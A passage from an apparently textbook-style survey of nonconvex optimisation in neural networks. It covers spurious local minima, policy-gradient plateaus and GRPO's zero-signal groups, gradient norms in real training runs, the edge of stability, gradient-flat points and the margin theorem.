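| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested |

With two or more extra units, no spurious minima appeared at the sizes tested. One extra unit helps a great deal in small networks but much less at k = 19, so larger networks may need more extra units. For k below 6, every run seemed to reach a global minimum. *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network* (Luo, Wu and Lee, 2018) proves that all local minima are global when there are two hidden units.

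A small gradient alone would not have shown that these runs ended near local minima, so Safran and Shamir also bounded the second and third derivatives. Suppose that at the final point the gradient norm is at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is λ > 0, and the third derivative in any direction nearby is at most B. At distance t from the point, the loss has then changed by at least

−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

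If this is positive for some t, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius t than at its centre. The lowest point on or inside the sphere therefore lies strictly inside it and is a local minimum. For k = 6, the calculation shows that a local minimum with a loss of about 0.025 lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the final point. The computer ran the check with guaranteed precision, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

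In that minimum, five units nearly match their targets and the sixth points partly opposite to its target. The other five adjust slightly to compensate, which removes the gradient that would turn the sixth around. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, find that the local minima fall into families according to the number of reversed units, and that each family has its own loss. In 10,000 simulated runs per width for a target network of 17 units, the final losses clustered at the predicted levels. Two extra units nearly eliminated the bad outcomes. More generally, extra units destabilise the simplest families, but families with more reversed units can persist.

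Widening a network does not always remove spurious local minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, construct a target network with two inputs and three ReLUs, whose weight vectors point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. A network trained to imitate this target has a spurious local minimum at every width from three upwards. For widths above three, they split one unit of the three-unit network into several copies that share its strength, and prove that the result is still a local minimum. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to end at such a minimum.

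Adding a skip connection, a learned linear function from the input directly to the output, can help where extra width does not. Zimmermann and colleagues use the identity relu(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 to show that the skip connection can represent the linear half of every unit, so the hidden layer only has to fit the absolute values. Every local minimum with nonnegative output weights is then a perfect fit, provided that the target network has positive output weights, its weight vectors all lie in one plane, and the learning network is at least as wide as the target. They conjecture that the result also holds when the weight vectors do not lie in a plane. The proofs come with formal versions in Lean.

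### Minimising over a ball

In *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization*, Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues (2026) argue from results like these that stationarity should no longer be the measure of success. A small gradient gives information only about the loss near one point, and even methods that escape saddles provide only stronger local guarantees. They instead ask when an algorithm finds a good solution, and they study the ball-proximal method, which uses no gradients and moves at each step to the point with the lowest loss within a fixed distance t of the current one.

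The function |x| + 10 sin x has infinitely many local minima. From x = 20, gradient descent with a small step size stops at the nearest one, about 17.2, where the function is about 7.2. The ball-proximal method with t = 2π also moves to 17.2 first, but then continues to 10.9, 4.6 and finally −1.5, the global minimum, where the function is about −8.5.

Gruntkowska and colleagues prove that the method reaches a global minimum under two assumptions. One is that a point can be the only lowest point in the ball around it only if it is a global minimum. This allows local minima, provided that a point at least as low exists within distance t. The other assumption concerns a step from x to u when no global minimum is within reach. For some fixed global minimum x*, the triangle with corners x, u and x* must have an angle of at least 90 degrees at u. By the law of cosines,

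‖u − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − ‖x − u‖²,

so each step lowers the squared distance to x* by at least the square of its length. Steps can be shorter than t, but never too many in a row, and every three steps lower the squared distance by at least t²/3 until a global minimum is within reach. In the example above, this guarantees success within 108 steps, whereas the run needed four.

Many functions that violate the PL inequality satisfy the angle condition, but the two-weight loss does not satisfy it for any t. From (t, −t), the loss is lowest in the ball at both (t, 0) and (0, −t). The condition holds at (t, 0) only if the minimum x* = (a, b) has b ≥ 0, and at (0, −t) only if a ≤ 0. No point with ab = 1 satisfies both. The method can still reach a global minimum of this loss, and does so in three steps from the saddle with t = 0.5.

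The greater difficulty is computing each step. If the ball is large enough to contain a global minimum, a single step solves the problem, so finding the lowest point in the ball can be as hard as the original task. Gruntkowska and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method as a tool for theory. A practical version has to approximate the step, for instance by replacing the loss with its linear approximation inside the ball. With the Euclidean norm, this gives a gradient step of fixed length, and with the spectral norm it gives a step like Muon's. Both use only the gradient at the current point, so the guarantee for the exact method no longer applies.

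## Why can reinforcement learning stall far from the optimum?

Reinforcement learning can stall because the gradient of its objective is small both when success is very rare and when it is almost certain. A network acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected reward. The network acts according to a policy, which gives each possible action a probability.

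A policy with a single weight θ already shows the problem. Suppose it succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic function of θ, and that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The expected reward is then p, and its gradient is

dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

At p = 10⁻⁶ the gradient is also about 10⁻⁶. The policy easily passes a test for ε-stationarity with ε = 10⁻³, although its expected reward is almost the worst possible. A policy with p = 0.999999 has the same gradient. (Maximising p is the same as minimising the nonconvex loss 1 − p, so the earlier theorems apply.)

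This objective has no stationary point at any finite θ, so gradient ascent eventually escapes, but with a step size of 1 it takes about a million steps to raise p from 10⁻⁶ to ½. Supervised training on the correct action minimises −log p, whose gradient has size 1 − p, and achieves the same increase in about 15 steps.

### When a small gradient means a good policy

Most policies must take many actions in a row. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, so the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter most. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward.

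Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state and action. In the simplest case the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, and projected gradient ascent keeps them valid. The value is not a concave function of these probabilities, but it has a property called gradient domination, which plays a similar role to the PL inequality:

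shortfall ≤ D/(1 − γ) · G.

The shortfall is the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value. G is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy, and it is zero exactly at KKT points. D, the distribution-mismatch coefficient, is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there. If D is finite, every KKT point is an optimal policy.

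A suboptimal policy always has a better action available in some state that an optimal policy visits. Making this action more likely raises the value in proportion to how often the current policy reaches that state. Starting some training episodes in that state guarantees a minimum number of visits, and so a minimum gain.

Without such coverage, the gradient can be tiny at a very poor policy. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of H + 2 states in which every run starts at one end, the only reward is at the other, and one of four actions leads towards it. If H = 1,000 and the policy gives this action a probability below ¼ in every state, their bounds put the gradient and the second derivatives below 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the value is at least 125 below the optimum, where no value can exceed 1,001. Methods that escape saddles through negative curvature don't help when the curvature is this small.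 Some algorithms that deliberately explore unfamiliar states can solve the chain with a polynomial number of samples.

### Softmax plateaus

Networks usually compute action probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^θ, where θ is the action's score. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to an action's score contains that action's probability as a factor. A very unlikely action therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient, however good it is, so a small gradient no longer implies a small G.

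Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that softmax policy gradient, which is gradient ascent on the scores, converges to an optimal policy if training can start in every state and the step size is small enough. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, add a rate. With a single state and one best action, the shortfall after t steps is at most

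1/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the run ever gives the best action. If all K actions start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K. Both results assume exact gradients.

The starting probabilities can greatly affect how long gradient ascent takes. Mei and colleagues consider three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), gradient ascent gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it takes more than 7,000 steps to leave the neighbourhood of the second-best action. That action starts out five times as likely as the best one and is almost as good, so its score rises faster. Once it has nearly all the probability, the gradient has length about 0.14q, where q is the best action's probability.

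Only some changes to the objective remove the plateau. Mei and colleagues prove that adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, makes convergence exponentially fast, though to a slightly different policy and with a constant in the exponent that can be small. In the one-weight example, an entropy bonus of strength 1 multiplies the gradient at p = 10⁻⁶ by only about 15. Agarwal and colleagues use a stronger penalty based on the logarithms of the action probabilities. At strength 0.01, it raises the gradient at p = 10⁻⁶ to about 0.005, so the policy no longer passes the test with ε = 10⁻³. They prove that near-stationary points of this modified objective are near-optimal if D is finite and the penalty is weak enough.

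Another option is the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities. In the one-weight example, this turns the gradient p(1 − p) into 1, and p passes ½ after 14 steps. For tabular softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to come within ε of the optimal value, regardless of the number of states. This bound again assumes exact gradients, which an algorithm cannot compute from samples that contain no successes.

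### How a 1/t rate can hide an exponential delay

The 1/t rate also holds for problems with many states, but Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how little it may promise. They construct problems with |S| states and at most three actions per state on which softmax policy gradient needs at least about

(1/η) · |S|^(2^(C/(1 − γ)))

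steps to bring the average shortfall below 0.07, where η is the step size and C is a positive constant. This happens even with exact gradients, equal initial probabilities for all actions, and training that starts in every state equally often.

The states form a chain in which the best action pays off only once the policy has learned to act well in earlier states. Until then, other actions look better, so training keeps lowering the probability of the best action. By the time the best action looks better, it is so unlikely that training hardly changes its score. The time to learn a state grows at least as fast as the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

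Both theorems can hold because the constant c in the 1/t bound depends on the problem. For any fixed problem, c is positive, so the shortfall eventually shrinks like 1/t. In the construction of Li and colleagues, c is so small that the bound is uninformative for an enormous number of steps. The mismatch coefficient there is at most |S|, so poor coverage of the states does not explain the delay. The run also meets the usual first-order guarantee long before it finds a good policy, because the value is L-smooth with an L that depends only on γ.

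### Groups of answers that all fail

Developers train language models with the same kind of pass-or-fail reward. The model writes its answer to a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an automatic checker gives the answer a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of G answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely.

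If the answers in a group all fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward gradient. For a success probability p and a group of G answers, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table compares this probability with the true gradient of the one-weight policy.

| Success probability p | True gradient p(1 − p) | Groups of 16 with no signal |
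|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 18.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 98.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 99.998% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 98.4% |

The estimated gradient can be zero even when the true gradient is not. If p = 0.001 and we leave out the division by the standard deviation, about 98.4% of groups give an estimate of exactly zero, while a group with one success gives about 0.059. The average over all groups is about 0.0009, close to the true gradient.

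Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the average update in very large groups is then proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p). At p = 10⁻⁶, the update would be a thousand times larger. But groups of 16 answers so rarely include a success that the average update in the one-weight example is only about 0.000004.

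Groups without a signal are common in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics data set, and it failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had zero gradient at the worst point of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. A run of failures cannot establish the book's conclusion that the model could not have learned the task even in principle. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 128 attempts will all fail 28% of the time. Qu and colleagues trained on problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts, and with enough steps ordinary training still earned some reward on about 6% of them.

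### When the true gradient is small too

Better sampling cannot fully prevent stalling, because the true gradient can itself be small. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) proves that the size of the true gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible answers. The constant depends on the answer length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. A model that nearly always fails on a prompt has a small σ, so its true gradient for that prompt is also small.

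To separate this effect from poor sampling, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several random labels per example. They then rewarded a single label per example, which in some cases was not one of the earlier labels. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they prove that reinforcement learning needs at least on the order of 1/σ² steps, compared with log(1/σ) for supervised training. The one-weight example has the same gap, with a million steps for reinforcement learning and 15 for supervised training.

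A short supervised phase also helped language models. On NarrativeQA, a data set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and larger learning rates, more random sampling and entropy bonuses did not improve on this. Supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. When the supervised phase used only 1% of the examples and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase.

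### How the remedies performed

The simplest remedy is to filter out groups without a signal. *DAPO* (2025) keeps only groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates but, according to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), discards most of the hard prompts. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), filtering with groups of eight improved the training objective but not task accuracy, and it used more computation. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave a strong signal. Accuracy rose faster at first, but the baseline eventually caught up.

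Artificially making the advantages nonzero has worked less well. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) added imaginary failures to groups in which every answer was correct. All three versions did worse than plain GRPO, because the extra failures contain no information about which correct answers are better. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which trains models on operations-research problems, tested a "virtual reward" for groups without a signal. Validation accuracy peaked at 47.2% after 80 updates and fell to 44.4% by update 200, while answers grew to 2.3 times the baseline length. Of the methods compared, shifting most of the sampling away from easy prompts gave the best final accuracy, 48.9%.

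Partial credit helps only if some failures are better than others. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* grades failures by severity, which restores a signal when the grades within a group differ. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested methods that score individual reasoning steps on a path-finding task with ten branches of length ten. One method scores a step by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by sampling continuations. Every continuation failed, so every score was zero, and sampling more did not help. Another uses a stronger model to continue from each step. This gave nonzero scores about half the time, but the trained model still never solved the task and often ended up repeating words or characters.

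Mixing in easier examples, with five branches of length five, let the model learn the original task without any change to the algorithm. Examples with only two branches, or with branches of length two, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that fail on larger graphs.

Adding easier problems worked less well in mathematics. Qu and colleagues found that it sped up early progress on the hard problems, but the model ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. This may be because mathematics problems can require unrelated ideas, whereas all the path-finding examples call for the same search procedure. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, and a closely related one did better.

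Their own method gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. They choose the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once, and train on the problem both with and without it. After this training, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts than after standard training, without being given the openings. The openings resemble the starting states in the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues, because they let training begin in states that a good policy would visit, where success is common enough to produce a gradient.

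Larger groups make zero estimates less frequent, and *Reinforce-Ada* draws its extra samples for the prompts that need them. But at p = 0.001, a group needs 693 answers for an even chance of at least one success, and at p = 10⁻⁶ about 693,000. Even with a perfect estimate, the one-weight policy would still need a million steps.

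## Do real training runs end at stationary points?

Networks that fit all their training data often come close to a stationary point, but larger networks often don't. In several measurements on ImageNet and on large text collections, the gradient norm stayed about the same or even grew while the loss fell.

Checking this requires the gradient over the whole training set, or over a very large sample of it. Training software usually logs the gradient of a single minibatch, which sampling noise keeps above zero even at an exact minimum. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ², then for minibatches of B examples

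average squared minibatch norm = ‖∇f‖² + σ²/B.

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated the gradient norm on ImageNet for ResNet-101, an image classifier. Their estimate fell from 2.68 to 0.70 as they enlarged the sample to about 160,000 images, which shows how much sampling noise can inflate it. The last three estimates were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70, so noise can account for little of the final value.

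### The measurements

In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (2024), Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky measured gradients on the full training set for image classifiers and on 100,000 examples for the language models BERT and GPT-2. Defazio reports minibatch gradient norms for a small language model, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues report them for a larger one in *OPEN-1B* (2026).

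| Network and data | Optimiser | Gradient measured on | Gradient norm during training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SGD with momentum, AdamW | all training data | fell | Tran and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | SGD with momentum, AdamW | all training data | rose | Tran and colleagues |
| BERT (110 million weights), C4 text | AdamW | 100,000 examples | fell | Tran and colleagues |
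| GPT-2 (124 million weights), Pile text | SGD with momentum, AdamW | 100,000 examples | hardly fell | Tran and colleagues |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | SGD | about 160,000 images | roughly level | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-style model (120 million weights), FineWeb-Edu text | AdamW | minibatch | more than doubled near the end | Defazio |
| OPEN-1B (1.6 billion weights), web text and code | AdamW | minibatch | median 0.129 | Donaghy and colleagues |

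CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 small training images, and a ResNet can fit them almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gradient norm goes to zero there. This is expected because, as the loss on an example approaches zero, the network's probability for the correct class approaches one, and the example's gradient also approaches zero if the weights stay bounded. Fitting the data does not explain the BERT result, however, because that run ended before completing one full pass through C4.

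The OPEN-1B run took 80,957 steps and never repeated a document. After the warm-up, 95% of the logged gradient norms were below 0.226. The norm of the full-data gradient cannot exceed the average norm of the minibatch gradients at the same weights, so most of the run would probably count as ε-stationary with ε = 0.25. Yet the loss on held-out text fell from 3.09 after 2,544 steps to 2.58 at the end. At that tolerance, a test for ε-stationarity would not distinguish the early model from the finished one.

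Gradient norms are also a poor guide to which optimiser trains faster. Momentum often speeds up training in practice. But in *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization*, Kim and Yun prove lower bounds on the average gradient norm with momentum that can exceed the upper bounds without it, even if each method uses its best constant step size. Their results cover SGD, sign descent and Muon.

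### Why the gradient can grow late in training

Defazio attributes the late increase in gradient length in the 120-million-parameter run to an interaction between normalisation, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. In a layer that feeds directly into a normalisation layer, halving the weights doubles the gradient without changing the loss. At a constant learning rate η, weight decay with coefficient λ brings the ratio of such a layer's gradient length to its weight length to about √(2λ/η).

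Most schedules lower η towards zero, which raises this target ratio, so the weights shrink and the gradient grows. If η falls to a hundredth of its peak, the target ratio rises tenfold. At the new balance, a layer that still computes the same function has weights about 0.32 times as long and a gradient about 3.2 times as long. A real run may not reach this balance, because the low learning rate also slows the shrinking.

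To fix this, Defazio multiplies the weight decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak value, which keeps the target ratio constant. This removed most of the increase for the language model and also lowered its loss. On ImageNet, it eliminated the sharp rise at the end of training but not a slower rise throughout the run, whose cause Defazio leaves open.

The part of the increase caused by shrinking weights does not mean that the network has moved away from a solution. The shrinking can still disrupt training, because halving the weights of such a layer also quadruples its curvature. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) found in *Weight-norm Criticality* that stronger weight decay caused more frequent loss spikes in a 187-million-parameter transformer and a ResNet-50, but not in small networks without normalisation.

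A growing gradient norm can also come from a bug. In an earlier run of OPEN-1B, the norm rose slowly from about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues found that their low-precision attention code was returning zero gradients for some weights, and that a scaling parameter kept growing to compensate.

### The loss can settle while the weights keep moving

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101 for 90 epochs, or passes through ImageNet, and divided the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch stage the loss levelled off while the gradient norm stayed roughly constant, and the noise in the gradient increased over the run. The average loss over an epoch varied much more smoothly than the loss at the epoch's last step, which suggests that the weights were still moving around.

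The two-weight network behaves similarly at a step size of 1.1. Every minimum has a sharpness of at least 2, above the stability limit of 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82, so gradient descent cannot settle at any of them. A run from (1.1, 1) soon alternates between about (1.116, 1.116) and (0.815, 0.815). The gradient has length 0.39 at both points, and the losses are about 0.030 and 0.057. The average loss settles at 0.043 while the weights keep alternating.

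A training run that alternates between two points spends half its time at each. Another step leaves that distribution unchanged, so it is an invariant measure, as are the stationary distributions of SGD. Zhang and colleagues propose that training converges to an approximately invariant measure when it does not converge to a point.

The proof starts from the fact that the average change in the loss per step, over n steps, is the total change divided by n. If the loss stays bounded, this average goes to zero as n grows, even if the gradient stays large. With minibatches, the theorem concerns the expected change at each step, and random fluctuations limit the rate to order 1/√n.

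The harder part is to show that the loss stays bounded without assuming L-smoothness. The first theorem uses weight decay to show this, but its condition on the initial weights is very restrictive. With ReLU or tanh units, the condition implies that the network's outputs never exceed the weight-decay coefficient, so a network with a coefficient of 0.0001 could hardly learn anything. The second theorem assumes that the last layer uses batch normalisation and restricts only that layer's scale parameter, which is a much milder condition.

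Neither theorem bounds the final loss or proves that the average loss converges. Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample by Jean-Christophe Yoccoz, a bounded system whose running averages never converge. The weights' long-run distribution can also depend on where training starts. But according to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), some properties of the learned function can have the same long-run distribution from different starting points.

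A rough calculation shows what determines the size of the gradient on a plateau. Let G² be the average squared length of the minibatch gradient and h the average curvature along the steps. The expected change in the loss per step is then about

−η‖∇f‖² + ½η²hG².

The two terms cancel when

‖∇f‖² ≈ ½ηhG².

Zhang and colleagues derive the same relation without the factor ½, and call their argument heuristic. If h and G stay the same, a smaller step size leads to a smaller gradient, but if h grows in proportion to 1/η, the gradient stays the same length.

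### The edge of stability

The curvature adapts to the step size when networks train with exact gradients. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of η = 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached the stability threshold, 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

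But the run did not diverge. The loss kept falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues found this behaviour, which they call the edge of stability, across a range of step sizes, architectures and tasks. With momentum, the sharpness levels off at a different threshold, for example 3.8/η for Polyak momentum with a momentum parameter of 0.9.

At the edge of stability, the descent lemma no longer guarantees that a step lowers the loss. Why the sharpness rises is unknown. It rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, it usually falls again at the end of training.

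The self-stabilisation mechanism of Damian and colleagues explains why it stops near 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. One step changes them approximately as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x,
y → y + η(α − βx²/2).

α is the rate at which moving down the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. While x is small, y increases. Once y is positive, x changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle begins again.

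The typical size of the oscillation is √(2α/β). Multiplying by the curvature gives the length of the gradient along the sharpest direction, about

(2/η)·√(2α/β).

For the same α and β, halving the step size would therefore double this part of the gradient. The formula also suggests why the gradient can still vanish on CIFAR-10. As a network fits its data, the loss pushes the weights less and α goes to zero, so the oscillation can die out.

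*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) averages out the oscillations to obtain a smooth path, the central flow, which is gradient flow on the loss, restricted to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The original derivation was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent on losses of the form g + εh, as εh becomes very weak compared with g. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives another continuous-time model, which also reproduces the loss spikes and swings in sharpness.

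### Would smaller steps or longer training help?

The runs with large gradients may have used steps that were too large or ended too early. The step size was too large in the two-weight network, where reducing it from 1.1 to 0.5 ends the oscillation and the run converges to a minimum. The CIFAR-10 results also show that ordinary training can come close to a stationary point.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reply on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-101 for 90 epochs at constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and found larger gradient norms at the lower rates. They also extended the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs. The loss fell substantially, but the gradient norm did not decrease, and they saw no clear progress after about epoch 50.

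These tests do not rule out that much longer runs would help. At a tenth of the step size, gradient descent needs about ten times as many steps to move equally far, so 300 epochs at a step size of 0.01 correspond to only about 30 at 0.1. The measurements also don't contradict the convergence theorem for SGD. With L = 1,000, at the low end of the sharpness that Zhang and colleagues estimated, an initial excess loss of 6.9 and σ = 1, the theorem guarantees a gradient norm of 0.1 only after about 550 million steps. Training on ImageNet for 90 epochs with a batch size of 256 takes about 450,000 steps.

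A more serious problem for the reply is that L changes when the step size does. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at a step size of 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then reduced the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. In noisy training, Tran and colleagues estimated the curvature from the change in the gradient between successive steps. Their estimates, often between 1,000 and 1,000,000, also increased when the schedule lowered the learning rate.

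Lowering the learning rate still often lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a run has settled into an invariant distribution where the gradient isn't zero, a step with a small enough learning rate lowers the expected loss. The theorem covers only the first step after the change, so it does not show that the gradient later goes to zero.

Sufficiently small steps would avoid the edge of stability, but they can make training very slow. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, training took 3,700 steps at a stable step size and 1,000 at a larger one. The difference is much greater for standard networks. When they trained a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a stable step size would have to stay below about 0.0009.

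Some networks may not have a suitable stationary point nearby. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) points out that normalisation layers often divide a signal by its length plus a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero. In the networks it considers, stationary points exist only where the signal is about as small as that constant, and the sharpness there is very large.

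The reply is therefore convincing for networks that can fit their data. For the larger runs, enough additional training might still bring the gradient close to zero, but the experiments so far give little reason to expect this in runs of practical length.

### Searching for stationary points directly

An algorithm can look for stationary points by minimising the gradient norm or using Newton's method, instead of minimising the loss. In 2014, Yann Dauphin and colleagues used such a method to study the losses of small networks. They and later researchers reported that stationary points with high loss had many directions of negative curvature, while those with low loss had few. This suggested that bad local minima are rare or absent. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (2020), Frye, Simon and colleagues argue that many of the reported points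 may not have been stationary.

But these searches can stop where the gradient is not zero. The gradient of ½‖∇f‖² is H∇f, where H is the Hessian, and it is zero whenever ∇f lies in the kernel of H, the set of vectors that H maps to zero. Newton's method stops at the same points if it uses the standard generalised inverse when H has no inverse. Frye and colleagues call these points gradient-flat.

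The two-weight network has such a point at a = b = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. There the Hessian is

[ ⅓ −⅓ ]
[ −⅓ ⅓ ],

which maps (1, 1) to zero. The gradient points along (−1, −1) and has length 0.54, so both methods would stop at this point even though gradient descent would keep moving towards a minimum.

A gradient-flat point can also attract the search from a wide region. Reduced to one variable, an example from Frye and colleagues is

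x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x.

The function's only stationary point is x = −3, but its slope has a local minimum of about 3.3 at x = √2. Minimising the squared slope with small steps from any start above −√2 leads to √2, which is not a stationary point.

Frye and colleagues ran a version of Newton's method 100 times on a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The inputs were 10,000 images of digits reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. After 500 iterations, 14% of the runs had a gradient norm below 10⁻⁵ and had probably found a stationary point. Another 28% had ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest had reached neither. In 99 of the 100 runs, at least half the gradient lay in the Hessian's kernel at some point. The same method worked well on a linear network, whose stationary points are known exactly.

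The most gradient-flat points showed nearly the same relationship between loss and negative curvature as the earlier studies reported. The few likely stationary points did not follow this relationship; they had the same loss as a network with all its weights set to zero, and only a few directions of negative curvature. One earlier study accepted points with a gradient norm of up to 0.001, and many of the non-stationary points in this experiment would also have met that threshold.

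Frye and colleagues used very small networks, although they expect larger ones to have more gradient-flat regions because their Hessians tend to have larger kernels. They acknowledge that some gradient-flat points with very small gradients may lie near stationary points. Their results therefore weaken the numerical evidence that bad local minima are rare, but do not show that training often ends in one.

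## What do stationarity and KKT conditions reveal about a trained network?

At a stationary point, a network's weights satisfy equations that also involve the training data. Researchers have used such equations to recover dozens of training images from the weights of small classifiers, and to work out which features of its input a layer amplifies. If a classifier trains without weight decay and fits all its data, its weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge. For many networks, this direction satisfies the KKT conditions of a different problem, maximizing the margin between the classes, though it need not be the best solution.

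### Weights that grow forever

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1. Its output on an input x is a number Φ(θ; x), where θ is the vector of all its weights, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. The product q = yΦ(θ; x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual loss for one example is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), which is close to the exponential loss e^(−q) when q is large. Both losses fall as q grows but never reach zero.

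A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^k. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks have this property if they have no biases or skip connections, and k is then the number of layers. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

θ·∇q = kq.

If the network classifies every example correctly, every q is positive, so scaling up the weights raises every q and lowers the loss to first order. The gradient therefore cannot be zero at such weights.

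In the two-weight network with input 1 and label 1, the exponential loss is e^(−ab). From (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises each weight to about 3.1 after 10,000 steps and about 4.2 after ten million. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so the weights become nearly equal in size as they grow. From any start where ab is positive, the direction of the weight vector (a, b) approaches that of (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

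### The margin theorem

The margin is the smallest q among the training examples. Dividing it by ‖θ‖^k gives the normalised margin, which depends only on the direction of the weights. Maximising it is equivalent to the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i,

because we can rescale any weights that classify the data correctly until their margin is exactly 1, and directions with a larger normalised margin then need shorter weights.

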